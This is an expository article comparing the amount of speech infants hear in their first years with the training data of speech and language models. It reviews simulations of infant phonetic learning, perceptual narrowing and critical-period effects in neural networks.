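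Many researchers now use a small recorder that the child wears all day. In *Self-Supervised Speech Representations Track Spoken Language Convergence to Adult Models* (2026), 34 children with hearing loss wore a recorder called LENA in a special shirt. Parents switched it on when the child woke and let it run for up to 16 hours. The 59 recordings totaled 925 hours. If each hour of noisy family audio takes ten hours to transcribe, one person working full time would need more than four years to transcribe them all.

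Software therefore does most of the analysis, finding the stretches that contain speech and labeling the speaker in each as a woman, a man, the child or another child. It often makes mistakes when people talk over each other or a sibling sounds like the child. LuCiD's *When to lean on LENA measures* lists speaker identification among the LENA system's weaknesses, along with its cost and its insensitivity to context. *BabyHuBERT* (2025) presents a newer model for the same task, trained on home recordings because models trained on clean adult speech perform poorly on them.

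LENA then estimates the number of adult words from the sound, without recognising any of them. Researchers transcribe a few minutes of each recording to check these estimates or to find out who was talking to whom, but they have to assume that those minutes represent the rest.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as input. In *Characterization of children's verbal input in a forager-farmer population*, Scaff, Casillas and colleagues (2024) counted speech around children in lowland Bolivia. Their total was four times as high when they included background and overlapping speech as when they included only near, clear speech.

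### A thousand days in fifteen homes

In *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project*, Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues (2026) put cameras and microphones in the main living areas of 15 American homes with 17 infants. They avoided short samples by recording for about 12 hours a day, over a median of 944 days.

Their software picked out the minutes that contained speech, used the video to find the room the infant was in, and transcribed the sound from that room. The eight families they have fully processed yielded between about 1,500 and 6,200 hours per infant. These totals include every full minute that contained any speech, even one short sentence, so the infants heard fewer hours of actual talk. Such minutes made up between 23 and 60 percent of the recorded time, or roughly three to seven hours of a 12-hour day.

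The team checked the software against people's judgements of 100 random minutes per home. About a quarter of the minutes the software marked as containing both the infant and speech did not contain both, and it missed about a tenth of the minutes that did. Together these errors would make the totals nearly a fifth too high. But the system also missed anything said in other rooms, on outings or after the cameras went off in the evening.

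Transcription was harder, with the software making about 51 word errors per 100 words compared with a human transcript. But two people transcribing the same clip differed by almost as much, 49 per 100. Much of the speech in a home, when recorded by a microphone across the room, is too faint or muddled for anyone to be sure what was said.

The recordings also show how much word use varies. Raviv and colleagues compared word frequencies in nine collections, the recordings from each of the eight homes and a large public archive of talk with children. On average, about half of the words had a similar frequency in no more than four of the nine. A short sample is therefore a poor guide to the words one child hears. It should be a better guide to speech sounds, because most phonemes occur many times an hour in any home.

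### Differences between families and cultures

The psychologist Michael Frank pooled hand-transcribed recordings of 42 American children for *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*. Adults spoke an average of 1,537 words an hour to the children. With 12 waking hours a day, that comes to about 18,000 words a day and 6.7 million a year. *Cognitive Science in the era of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) assumes only nine waking hours, which would reduce the yearly total to 5 million. The hourly rate hardly changed between 8 and 36 months of age in four other sets of recordings, so it is fair to assume a constant rate for those ages.

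Families vary a great deal around this average. Frank's estimate of the spread implies that about two-thirds of American children hear between 3.9 and 11.5 million words a year addressed to them. Small samples can show larger differences. *Language Origins Viewed in Spontaneous and Interactive Vocal Rates* reports that among 12 families in Memphis, the most talkative parents addressed 4.8 utterances a minute to their infants and the least talkative 0.32, a fifteenfold difference.

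How often people vocalise to infants differs more between societies than between rich and poor Americans. *A systematic review suggests marked differences in the prevalence of infant-directed vocalization* (Cristia, 2022) covers 29 reports on 1,314 infants, in which observers noted whether anyone was vocalising to the infant. Outside North America, the median was 12.6 percent of observations for urban infants and 3.6 percent for rural ones. In the United States, it was 16.4 percent in better-off homes and 15.1 percent in poorer ones. These percentages can't be converted directly into hours, because an observation counts even if the vocalising lasted for only part of it.

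Infants also overhear speech between other people. The 2016 paper estimates that 62 to 64 percent of the speech children hear is addressed to them, but recordings from several cultures suggest that they hear more speech between adults than speech addressed to them. It is unclear how much overheard speech helps. It contains the same phonemes, but the American infants who only heard recordings of Mandarin learned nothing measurable from them.

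Bergelson and her colleagues (2023) analysed more than 40,000 hours of day-long recordings of 1,001 children on six continents. Children who heard more adult talk also vocalised more, while their mothers' education made no reliable difference. The influence may run in both directions, because talkative children get more replies.

### Counting the first year

Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, gives about 100,000 words a month for children in homes with little talk and a million as a soft upper bound. The 2016 paper allows 400 milliseconds per word, or 9,000 words in an hour of unbroken speech. At that rate, Frank's range is 22 minutes to 3 hours 40 minutes of speech a day. Rounded up, these figures give a low case of half an hour and a high case of four hours.

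In the low case, half an hour a day for a year is about 183 hours, which at 9,000 words an hour is about 1.6 million words. The other figures use the same calculation.

| Age | Low case (½ hour a day) | High case (4 hours a day) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 90 hours, 0.8 million words | 730 hours, 6.6 million words |
| 10 months | 150 hours, 1.4 million words | 1,220 hours, 10.9 million words |
| 12 months | 180 hours, 1.6 million words | 1,460 hours, 13.1 million words |

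An average American infant is nearer the high case. The 18,000 words a day that adults address to the child take about two hours to say. If those words are 63 percent of what the child hears, the total is a little over three hours a day, or nearly 1,200 hours a year, which is close to the yearly amount in the simulation Räsänen describes. In a very talkative home, the total could exceed four hours a day.

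Papers about speech models often describe a few hundred hours of audio as comparable to what an infant hears. This is about right for all the speech an average American infant hears by four or five months, or for the speech addressed to the infant over most of the first year. It is too low for all the speech the same infant hears by 12 months, and far too low for a three-year-old. A child has still heard only a few hundred hours by age three only in the low case.

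By ten months, when their perception of consonants is narrowing, infants have heard somewhere between 150 and 1,200 hours of speech. Most infants in the narrowing experiments grew up in cities in rich countries and probably heard several times the lower figure, so the experiments don't show that 150 hours are enough for narrowing. A direct test would compare narrowing in infants whose exposure researchers had measured.

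### Hearing before birth

These counts start at birth, but a fetus can hear during the last three months of pregnancy. Newborns prefer their mother's voice and can tell apart languages with different rhythms, which suggests they have already learned something about speech. If a fetus heard three hours of speech a day, the last 12 weeks of pregnancy would add about 250 hours, a fifth of what an average American infant hears in the first year after birth.

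A fetus probably learns less about speech in an hour than an infant does, because the fetus is asleep most of the time and hears little of the consonants. Räsänen describes simulations in which prenatal exposure changed how a model's later skills developed but did not generally make the model more like real infants.

### Trillions of words

In a 2023 article, Frank estimated the data gap, the ratio of the words a large language model trains on to the words a child hears, at 10,000 to 100,000. Published training totals at the time included 500 billion tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3 and about a trillion for DeepMind's Chinchilla. Frank compared these with the 6 to 60 million words a child has heard by age five.

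Those totals are small by current standards. DeepSeek trained the larger of its 2026 models on 33 trillion tokens, more than 20 times Chinchilla's total. In 2025, two other Chinese companies also reported their figures: Alibaba used 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3, and Moonshot AI used 15.5 trillion for Kimi K2. Many developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, do not usually publish the figure for their best models, so the comparison here relies on openly available ones.

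Comparing a model's training data with the language a child hears requires converting tokens to words. Poli (2024) converts the 1.4 trillion tokens of LLaMA, a 2023 model from Meta, into roughly 800 billion words, or 0.57 words per token. The ratio was 0.51 in Frank's transcripts of talk with children. At 0.57 words per token, DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are about 19 trillion words. The conversion is rough because part of the training data is computer code or Chinese, where "word" has no clear meaning. However, an error of a third would hardly affect the comparison.

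| Child | Words so far | Model's words for each of the child's |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 1, low case | 1.6 million | 12 million |
| Aged 1, high case | 13 million | 1.4 million |
| Aged 12, low case | 20 million | 960,000 |
| Aged 12, high case | 210 million | 90,000 |

The figures for age 12 are based on the assumption that a child keeps hearing speech at the same rate. The high case also includes 50 million words of reading, because Frank estimates that a keen reader reads about 10 million words a year, and such a child might have been reading for five years.

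Current models are trained on about 300,000 to 3 million times as much language as a five-year-old, the child in Frank's comparison, has heard. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) gives a more cautious range of 1 to 10 trillion words for current models, and 10 to 100 million for a child in early development. By these figures, the ratio is at least 10,000.

The gap has grown since 2023 only because developers train models on more text to make them better at a wide range of tasks. The ratio therefore reflects how much text developers choose to use, which may be far more than a model needs to learn a language.

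### Thousands of hours

The gap is much smaller for speech models, which are the closer comparison for an infant learning sounds. According to *BabAR* (2026), the basic versions of HuBERT and two similar models, wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM, were trained on 960 hours of English audiobooks. That is less than an average American infant hears in a year.

Other versions used more. *BabAR* lists one model trained on 4,300 hours of recordings from American homes, another, BabyHuBERT, trained on 13,000 hours of home recordings in many languages, and a multilingual version of wav2vec 2.0 trained on 53,000 hours of adult speech. *Self-Supervised Models for Phoneme Recognition* (2025) describes a collection of 60,000 hours of English read aloud, which would take a child 60 years to hear at a thousand hours a year. Speech recognisers that learn from transcripts use even more, and the first version of OpenAI's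 Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours.

The largest of these self-supervised models was trained on about 60 times as much speech as a one-year-old has heard, while a large text model is trained on millions of times as many words as the child has heard. Small speech models are commonly trained on about as much data as an infant gets, but a language model trained on so little would be very unusual.

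### What the ratio leaves out

The number of hours of audio in a training set doesn't show how many times a model goes through them. Hsu and colleagues trained the basic HuBERT for 650,000 steps, with up to 47 minutes of audio in each. This comes to about 500,000 hours, or more than 500 passes through the same 960 hours. An infant hears most sentences once, and although the brain may replay some of them later, perhaps during sleep, nobody can count those repetitions. For large text models, developers usually report the number of tokens processed, which counts a document twice if the model processes it twice.

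The ratio also leaves out what children see, touch and do. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old had taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as the largest language models had received as text. Much of that visual data is repetitive, however. Children born blind also learn to speak well, so sight may help but can't be essential for learning a language from so few words.

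Noise, by contrast, makes the infant's task harder. Räsänen notes that speech in a typical home is 0 to 10 decibels louder than the background, which is one to ten times the power of the noise. A text model receives no noise, and *milk* is spelled the same way every time, with a space on either side. Audiobooks also have much less background noise than a kitchen, so even equal hours of speech do not give a model and an infant the same task.

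A child usually learns one or two languages, while the totals for large models cover many languages as well as computer code. Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens span 119 languages. If 1% of those tokens were in a given language, the model would still be trained on about 200 billion words of it, roughly 1,000 times as many as the 12-year-old has heard in the high case.

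## What speech models learn from an infant's amount of speech

A thousand hours of recordings contain about as much speech as an average American infant hears in a year, so researchers can compare what a speech model learns from that amount with what an infant learns. Over that year, infants get better at distinguishing many native contrasts and worse at distinguishing many non-native ones. In most simulations, researchers have looked for a native advantage, meaning that a model distinguishes the sounds of a language better if it was trained on that language than if it was trained on another. This advantage can arise even if both models improve on every contrast, as long as the native model improves more. It is therefore easier to reproduce than the full change in infants, which includes getting worse at many non-native contrasts.

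### R and l from a few hours of speech

*Early phonetic learning without phonetic categories* (Schatz, Feldman and colleagues, 2021) describes the first large simulation to reproduce a difference between groups of infants with a model trained on ordinary continuous speech. Feldman and colleagues rely on this model when they argue that infants learn a perceptual space.

The program is simpler than a neural network and doesn't predict anything. Every 10 milliseconds, it describes the speech with 39 numbers, which capture how the energy is spread across low and high frequencies. It then fits bell-shaped clusters to these descriptions and infers the number of clusters from the data. This is a kind of distributional learning, because clusters form where descriptions are common. The program represents a new syllable by the probability that each 10-millisecond slice belongs to each cluster.

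Schatz and colleagues trained one model on about 19.5 hours of English read aloud and another on the same amount of Japanese. They trained two more on about nine hours each of spontaneous English and Japanese. All the speakers were adults recorded with good microphones, since no recordings from infants' homes were clear enough. An average American infant hears 19 hours of speech in about six days.

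Schatz and colleagues compared the models on 1,295 contrasts with the ABX test. The model trained on the matching language did better on 81.7 percent of them. The English models made far fewer errors than the Japanese ones on r and l. The researchers then trained more models on smaller samples to find out how much speech this difference required. It appeared reliably after one hour of speech and widened with more.

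American and Japanese infants diverge on r and l in the same direction as the model, but much later. In Kuhl's experiment, the two groups still scored about the same at six to eight months, when an average American infant has heard several hundred hours of speech. The model may need less speech because its recordings were clean, or because a computer can detect a difference too small to show up in a head turn test. Either way, the one-hour figure doesn't show how little speech an infant needs. Schatz and colleagues say it is hard to relate how much data the model gets to how much speech an infant hears.

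The models formed more than ten times as many clusters as their languages have phonemes, and each cluster was typically active for about a quarter of the length of a phoneme, so the clusters did not correspond to consonants and vowels. When one speaker repeated a word ten times, the middle of the same phoneme fell into about two different clusters, and with different speakers it fell into about three. A learner can therefore have a native advantage without phonetic categories, though this doesn't settle whether infants have them.

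In *Input matters in the modeling of early phonetic learning*, Li, Schatz and colleagues found that changing the speech given to this model also changed what it learned, and that more plausible input brought it closer to infants.

### From 50 hours to 3,200

In *Simulating Early Phonetic and Word Learning Without Linguistic Categories* (2025), Marvin Lavechin and colleagues introduce a model called STELA and use it to test a much wider range of amounts of speech. STELA starts with contrastive predictive coding, in which a network learns to pick the true continuation of a recording from several candidates. A clustering program then replaces each of the network's vectors with the number of the nearest cluster, which turns speech into a string of numbers. Another network learns to predict the next number, much as a text model predicts the next token.

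STELA was trained on English or French audiobooks, in amounts ranging from 50 hours to 3,200, which represents the speech a child has heard by age three. Räsänen reports in a review that it scored 75 percent on native contrasts in the ABX test after 50 hours and over 81 percent after 3,200. The data doubled six times over that range, so each doubling added only about one percentage point on average.

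An average American infant hears 50 hours of speech in little more than two weeks. Much of the 75 percent score at that amount may come from the sounds themselves rather than from fast learning, since an r is physically closer to another r than to an l. In *The Learning Objective Governs Perceptual Narrowing*, Yoo (2026) ran an ABX test on a plain acoustic description of English speech, with no trained model, and got a score of about 73 percent. Yoo used different recordings, so the two scores can't simply be subtracted. STELA scored higher on its native language than on the other one at every amount of speech, which is a better sign of learning.

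STELA did worse with words. Lavechin and colleagues gave it pairs such as *camp* and the made-up *pamp*, and scored it correct when it assigned the real word a higher probability. They matched the pairs for syllable structure and permitted sound sequences, so STELA could not identify the real word just from which sequences English allows. After 3,200 hours, it chose correctly almost 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. A model that recognized a quarter of the words and guessed the rest would score about the same. Like children, STELA did better on words that occurred often.

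The test also covers only the sound of a word, not its meaning. Infants can see many of the things people talk about, and Räsänen describes several models that learn from speech and pictures together. Khorrami and Räsänen (2025) first trained one of these models on sound alone, to represent the first six months of life. They then gave it photographs with spoken captions that named 80 common objects as often as parents do. The number of words the model recognised grew much as it does in infants between 8 and 12 months. Without the earlier listening stage, the model did not learn words from the same captions.

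*Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* reports that HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 showed no native-language advantage in phoneme discrimination after training on clean speech. Yoo cites a 2022 study by Millet and Dunbar that compared models with French and English listeners and found a small native-language effect for contrastive predictive coding, but little for HuBERT or wav2vec 2.0. The amount of speech alone therefore can't predict whether a model will specialise in one language.

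### Recordings from children's homes

Lavechin and colleagues trained STELA on English and French recordings from devices that children wore at home (*Modeling early phonetic acquisition from child-centered audio data*, 2024). The model did not show the native advantage that it gains when trained on audiobooks.

They then gave the learner some inductive biases, abilities or assumptions it does not have to learn from the data. It could now separate speech from other sounds and tell speakers apart. The training program also altered the recordings to make the speech more varied. With this help, STELA regained only part of its native advantage.

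None of these biases involves knowledge of a particular language. Infants have related abilities, such as using the difference between the two ears to locate a voice and attending to one voice among several. The result suggests that hearing skills like these may greatly affect how much an infant learns from an hour of speech. It doesn't show that infants need built-in knowledge of phonemes.

It is also unclear what made the home recordings so hard to learn from, because they differ from audiobooks in noise, echo, speaking style and number of speakers all at once. To separate these factors, Räsänen and Kocharov (2025) proposed generating artificial speech that resembles parents' talk. A researcher could then, for instance, change only the speaking style and keep the words the same.

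### One model for each child

In *The Richness of Experience*, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model on the speech around each of eight children in the First 1,000 Days project. The recordings contained roughly 6 to 27 million words per child.

The model received each child's speech in order, day by day, with more hours per day as the child grew older and stayed awake longer. One part learned to sort speech into units 20 milliseconds long. Another part learned to predict the next unit, and when a sequence became reliably predictable, the model stored it in a dictionary of learned items. At the end of each day, the model also replayed samples of speech from earlier days, mostly recent ones. Raviv and colleagues compare this replay to the way sleep may strengthen memories.

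Over a simulated year, the units came to match English phonemes more closely, though they remained finer-grained. Each model learned thousands of words, and its vocabulary grew at about the same pace as the child's, which parents recorded on monthly checklists. The age at which children understood half the words on the checklist ranged from 12 to 22 months.

Raviv and colleagues trained these models on synthesised speech rather than the home recordings themselves. They used software to transcribe the recordings and a speech synthesiser to read the transcripts aloud. The models received realistic amounts of speech in a realistic order, but without the noise and echo that had caused STELA to fail. The transcripts also contained many errors.

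The match in vocabulary is also weaker evidence than it seems. Raviv and colleagues explain the differences between children with three settings of the model: the amount of replay, the number of updates per hour of speech, and the size of each update. Only two numbers describe the curve they fitted to each child's vocabulary, so three adjustable settings give the model a lot of flexibility to match it. The study also measures vocabulary differently for the model and the child. A word counts as known if the model has learned to predict its sequence of sounds, or if a parent reports that the child understands it.

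### How often the model repeats its data

HuBERT learns a good deal about phonemes before it finishes the first of its many passes through its recordings. In *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) tracked HuBERT as it trained on 960 hours of read English. At each of many points during training, they used labelled examples to train a small classifier to identify phonemes from HuBERT's vectors.

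On a scale from 0 to 1, HuBERT's best score was about 0.18 after 100 updates and 0.48 after 5,000. Each update used about four and a half minutes of audio, so after 5,000 updates the model had processed about 380 hours, less than half of the 960-hour collection. The score rose to 0.76 only after the equivalent of about 50 passes through the full collection.

Much of the improvement therefore came from an amount of speech that an infant could hear, but the best result took roughly 50,000 hours. The classifier shows only that the vectors contain information about phonemes, and Tanibata and colleagues warn against concluding that the model learns as a child does. Räsänen notes that models usually do best with many passes over the same data.

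### Adding speech before birth

In *Simulating prenatal language exposure in computational models*, Cruz Blandón, Gonzalez-Gomez and colleagues (2025) tested whether simulating the speech heard in the womb would make a model develop more like an infant. They trained each model in a single pass through the speech. Some models used contrastive predictive coding, and others predicted the upcoming sound directly, as a pattern of energy across frequencies.

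From 27 weeks of pregnancy until birth, the models received 2.6 hours of speech a day through a filter that mostly removes high frequencies. From birth to the age of 12 months, they received 2.9 hours of unfiltered speech a day. At those rates, a baby born at 40 weeks would hear about 240 hours before birth and 1,060 in the year after. The simulated preterm infant had less time in the womb and then spent a period in intensive care with only half an hour of speech a day.

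Cruz Blandón and colleagues tested the models on vowels, tones, permitted sound sequences and a preference for the way adults talk to babies. Prenatal speech changed how these abilities developed, but it did not bring the models closer to the infant data overall. The simulation therefore doesn't clearly support the idea that preterm babies are slower with tones because they missed weeks of hearing pitch in the womb. It doesn't rule the idea out either, because the filter is based on measurements from one study of sheep at one stage of pregnancy.

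### The missing decline

None of this explains why models don't get worse at foreign contrasts. As the English STELA models received more English, they got steadily better at French sounds, and the French models likewise got better at English sounds as they received more French. Infants get worse at many foreign contrasts over the same range of listening. But *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* describes a decline like the human one in a contrastive predictive coding model trained on clean speech. This conflicts with Räsänen's more detailed account, in which clean speech produced a native advantage but the non-native score kept rising.

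The choice of contrasts may explain part of the mismatch, since STELA's French score includes many contrasts that English shares, such as b and p, while infant studies mostly test foreign ones. If a model gains three points on each of 18 shared contrasts but loses ten on each of two foreign ones, its average still rises by 1.7 points, which hides a loss that an infant experiment would have found.

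A fairer test would use the same contrasts for models and infants. In 2023, Cruz Blandón and colleagues proposed such a framework, called MetaEval. It tests a model after increasing amounts of training speech, treats each amount as the model's age, and compares the resulting curve with the average of many infant experiments.

The decline in infants is small for r and l, and Tsuji and Cristia's pooled data did not establish one for vowels. So a model whose score on foreign vowels stays level would not clearly contradict the infant evidence. A score that keeps rising is harder to reconcile with that evidence, especially for consonants.

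Infants can tell many foreign sounds apart in their first months, but a neural network starts with random parameters, so it may also have too little of this ability to lose. In *Modeling the initial state of early phonetic learning in infants*, Poli, Schatz and colleagues (2024) tried to give a model a better start by training it on 500 hours of animal calls and other natural sounds before any speech. Cruz Blandón and colleagues report that this model could tell r from l at the start of speech training, while one without the extra training could not. After 500 hours of speech, however, the extra training made no major difference to how well the model told native and non-native sounds apart.

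If infants partly learn to ignore foreign differences they can still hear, an ABX test would miss similar learning in a model, because the test detects any difference that remains in the model's vectors. But that can't be the whole explanation, because full-term infants' mismatch responses to a foreign sound also declined in Peña and colleagues' study.

### Changing what the model has to predict

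Yoo tested whether the training task was the cause. In one task, reconstruction, the program hides 15 percent of the frames and the model has to fill in their original acoustic detail. In the other, prediction, the model has to pick the true next frame from a set of candidates. Both tasks used the same network and the same English recordings of adults talking to children. Yoo trained ten models on each task, each from different random starting values, and tested them on English and Mandarin.

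| First layer of the network | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Acoustic input, before any learning | 73.3% | 73.1% |
| After training on reconstruction | 72.0% | 70.8% |
| After training on prediction | 74.2% | 75.8% |

Reconstruction made the phonemes of both languages harder to distinguish than they were in the acoustic input, while prediction made them easier to distinguish. Both effects were larger for Mandarin. The difference between the tasks went in the same direction in all ten pairs of models. Reconstruction requires a model to keep more of the details that don't help to identify a phoneme than prediction does, which may explain why the reconstruction scores fell.

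With reconstruction, the biggest losses were on Mandarin contrasts that English lacks. The models lost 4.6 points on these during training, compared with 1.4 points on contrasts that English shares. This supports the suspicion that an average over all contrasts can hide a loss on the ones infant researchers test. The loss also occurred only in the first two of the network's four layers, so testing only the last layer, as is common, would have missed it.

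Reconstruction lowers models' scores on foreign languages, which resembles perceptual narrowing, but it also lowers their scores on the language they trained on. Yoo's models trained on Mandarin lost 4.7 points on Mandarin, while models trained on similar recordings of English lost 5.7. Most of the English-trained models' loss therefore had nothing to do with Mandarin being foreign to them. Across all the languages tested, models had a small but real native advantage, losing about 2.2 points less on the language they trained on.

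Yoo then tried six other ways of training, each based on an idea about what drives narrowing, to find one that would improve performance on English and worsen it on Mandarin. Each method either improved performance on both languages or worsened it on both.

| Training task | Change in English (points) | Change in Mandarin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguish English words by sound | +3.7 | +5.6 |
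| Link English words to their meanings, plus reconstruction | +2.1 | +3.7 |
| Pull sounds towards prototypes | −4.5 | −5.6 |
| Match the output of a slowly changing copy of the model | −9.8 | −7.0 |
| Distinguish words and pull sounds towards prototypes | −10.1 | −9.6 |
| Link English words to their meanings, with no other task | −15.2 | −14.8 |

Yoo argues that no single task can produce the infant pattern, because both languages share one internal representation, so any change to it affects both. The learner would need another signal about which differences matter in its own language. Word meanings are an obvious candidate, but the two attempts to use them failed.

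This conclusion goes further than the evidence. Feldman and colleagues use principal component analysis as their example. That single procedure could make native sounds easier to compare by removing irrelevant variation, and also remove a feature that only a foreign language needs. A shared representation therefore doesn't rule out gains in one language and losses in the other.

The experiment was also small. Each network had 7.1 million parameters, while the basic version of HuBERT has about 95 million. Training used 11.1 hours of speech, about what an average American infant hears in three and a half days and less than a quarter of the smallest amount given to STELA. Most of the six extra tasks were run with only one or a few sets of starting values. The experiment found no such pattern in a small model after 11 hours of speech, but it can't show whether one would appear after the several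 hundred hours that infants hear before their perception of consonants narrows.

Yoo replies that scale can't explain the difference between reconstruction and prediction, since both used the same network and data. This is true for the effect at 11 hours. But a score that falls early in training could recover later, and only longer training can show whether it does.

Even at this scale, an experiment with few models can miss a real effect. Yoo repeated one test, of how prediction changed the gap between English and Mandarin, on every possible set of three from the ten models. The change was clear across all ten models, but the test failed to detect it in 30 percent of the sets. Some reports that a model shows no infant-like change may therefore reflect too few training runs.

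### Which infant abilities the models match

The models do learn in the same order as infants. *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (De Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which models learned to distinguish phonemes before words. Räsänen notes that the order was the same even when the main task was to link speech with pictures. An infant could therefore learn sounds first because recognising words depends on them, without any separate drive to learn sounds.

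| Infant ability | Match in models | Speech used |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing native contrasts better than infants with another language do | Yes, for some models | Clean adult speech, from one hour for r and l |
| The same ability, learned from speech at home | Partly, with added biases | Recordings that children wore |
| Improving on native contrasts with more listening | Yes | Audiobooks, 50 to 3,200 hours |
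| Getting worse at foreign contrasts while native ones improve | No | Audiobooks up to 3,200 hours, and other speech for 11 hours |
| Telling many contrasts apart in the first months | Partly, after training on natural sounds | No speech needed |
| Recognising the sound of words | Weakly from audiobooks, better from synthetic speech | 3,200 hours of audiobooks, or a synthetic version of one child's input |

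A model can specialise in a language from as much speech as an infant hears, provided that the speech is clean and the training task is suitable. This removes one reason for thinking that infants must start with knowledge of phonemes, which was that a thousand hours of speech would be too little without it. It doesn't show that infants learn in the same way, because they manage with noisier speech and also lose the ability to hear some foreign contrasts. A stricter test would train a model on one child's unprocessed recordings, in order and with limited replay, and then test it on the contrasts used in laboratory studies of infants of the same age.

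## Whether artificial networks have critical periods

An artificial network has no hormones or perineuronal nets, so if it has a critical period, the cause must be learning itself or something its designers built in. Researchers have looked for three effects. Poor input early in training might do harm that good input can't repair later, as closing one eye does in kittens. A second language might become harder to learn the later it starts, as it does for migrants. And a network might retain its first language better the longer it was exposed to it. This seems to happen in people, since adults who emigrate keep most of their first language while children adopted abroad soon stop understanding theirs. A network could show one of these effects without the others.

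A network's plasticity depends partly on its learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually raise the rate over a short warm-up and then lower it gradually until training ends. A network trained this way loses plasticity on a schedule, much as a brain does in the maturational account. An experimenter testing whether learning alone can end a critical period has to hold the learning rate constant or check that the result doesn't depend on it.

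### Blurred pictures

Researchers first looked for critical periods in networks that classify pictures. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, trained a network to sort small photographs into ten kinds of object. For the first part of training, they shrank each picture from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarged it again, which removed fine detail roughly as a cataract would. They then trained the network on the sharp pictures for 160 passes, as many as they gave a comparison network trained only on sharp pictures. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the network remained less accurate than the comparison network, and at worst it made three times as many errors.

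Both the timing and the length of the blur mattered. When the researchers blurred the pictures for only 40 passes, starting at different points in training, the harm was greatest if the blur began around pass 30, while accuracy was still rising quickly. Blur late in training had little or no effect. Kittens' sensitivity to losing the use of one eye rises and falls with age in a similar way. A falling learning rate can't explain the result, because a network trained at a constant rate showed the same pattern over a longer stretch.

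Networks recovered fully from a period of training on upside-down pictures or shuffled labels. Training on pure visual noise instead of pictures did some lasting harm, but less than training on blurred pictures. Achille and colleagues suggest that blur does more harm because the network wrongly learns that pictures have no fine detail, whereas it learns nothing about pictures from noise.

To explain the critical period, they measured Fisher information, which is how much a network's output changes when one of its parameters changes slightly. The total rose steeply early in training, when blur did the most harm, and later fell even though accuracy was still improving. They also looked at which of the network's layers held the most influential parameters, where each layer works on the output of the one before. With sharp pictures, the middle layers came to matter most. After a long period of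 blur, the upper layers mattered most, and still did after the pictures became sharp.

This is good evidence that learning alone, without a biological timetable, can produce a critical period with a lasting effect. But the experiment is more like a child having cataracts than a child moving to another country, because blur degrades a picture, whereas a child's first language is not a degraded version of the second. A change of language might affect a network as blur does, or it might be as harmless as turning the pictures upside down.

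### Text models that change language

*Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues, 2024) tested the two effects that concern a change of language. The researchers used GPT-2, which predicts the next token, and RoBERTa, which fills in hidden tokens. Most experiments paired English with German, a related language, or Finnish, an unrelated one. Each language had about 600 million tokens of subtitles, books and Wikipedia articles. The English text was about 408 million words, twice what a 12-year-old in a talkative home has heard and read. The researchers varied the order of training.

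| Order of training | Human parallel |
|---|---|
| One language throughout | Someone who speaks one language |
| Both languages in alternation from the start | A bilingual from birth |
| First language, then only the second | An emigrant who loses all contact with the first language |
| First language, then both | A typical late learner |
| First language, then only the second, with a penalty on changing parameters | A late learner whose brain has become less plastic |

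The models trained for six passes over the data in each language. One of the tests used pairs of sentences such as *Many girls insulted themselves* and *Many girls insulted herself*, and a model was correct if it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

People who grow up with two languages usually end up knowing the second better than people who start it late. Models trained on both languages from the start, however, ended up slightly worse at English than models trained on German or Finnish first. With 48 passes per language instead of six, the two schedules gave nearly the same result, so starting English much later still did no harm.

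The comparison may favour the late starters, because by the end of training they were good at only one language. When the researchers trained models on English first and then switched to German or Finnish, the models quickly lost nearly all their English. Networks tend to lose what they have learned when they train on something else, which is called catastrophic forgetting. A model that has forgotten its first language can use all its parameters for the second, while one trained on both has to divide them. GPT-2's results fit this explanation, because it learned English less well when training on the first language continued at the same time, but RoBERTa's don't, because it learned English better that way.

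The models still lost much of their first language, German or Finnish, when they trained on it for longer (48 passes) before the switch, but continued exposure protected it. Constantinescu and colleagues point out that people don't seem to need continued exposure, because adults keep a first language they no longer hear. However, emigrants can still talk to themselves in their first language, whereas a model does nothing similar between updates.

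In a further experiment, the researchers trained GPT-2 first on one of ten other languages or the programming language Java, and then on English. In general, the less closely the first language was related to English, the worse the model predicted English text, but the effect was small. The grammar test showed no such pattern, and Java was better preparation for it than most of the human languages. The researchers suspect that many of the differences in grammar scores are random. Relatedness seemed to matter for grammar only in models trained with the penalty on changing parameters.

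### A penalty on changing parameters

To imitate a loss of plasticity, Constantinescu and colleagues used elastic weight consolidation, a method that other researchers had invented to reduce catastrophic forgetting. It adds a penalty to the loss while the model trains on the second language. Benymon, Whipps and Ghobadi (2026), in *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training*, a small follow-up study, give the formula in one line:

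total loss = L + λ Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

L is the ordinary prediction loss on the second language. θᵢ is the current value of parameter i, and θᵢ* is its value after training on the first language. Fᵢ is the parameter's Fisher information, which measures how much the model's first-language predictions depend on it. The researcher chooses λ, which sets the strength of the whole penalty. Σ is the sum of the penalties for all the parameters.

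Suppose λ is 20 and training on English moves two parameters by 0.1 each. If the first has a Fisher information of 0.5, its change adds 20 × 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.1 to the loss, while a second with a Fisher information of 0.001 adds only 0.0002. The penalty therefore discourages changes to parameters the model relies on for German but barely restricts those it hardly uses for German.

With this penalty, the models kept much of their first language and learned the second much less well, as late learners do. Extra training on the second language didn't close the gap. A stronger penalty protected the first language more but left them almost unable to learn the second. Keeping the first language at its full level raised the loss on the second by about 1.5, so the correct next token got less than a quarter of the probability it would otherwise have had.

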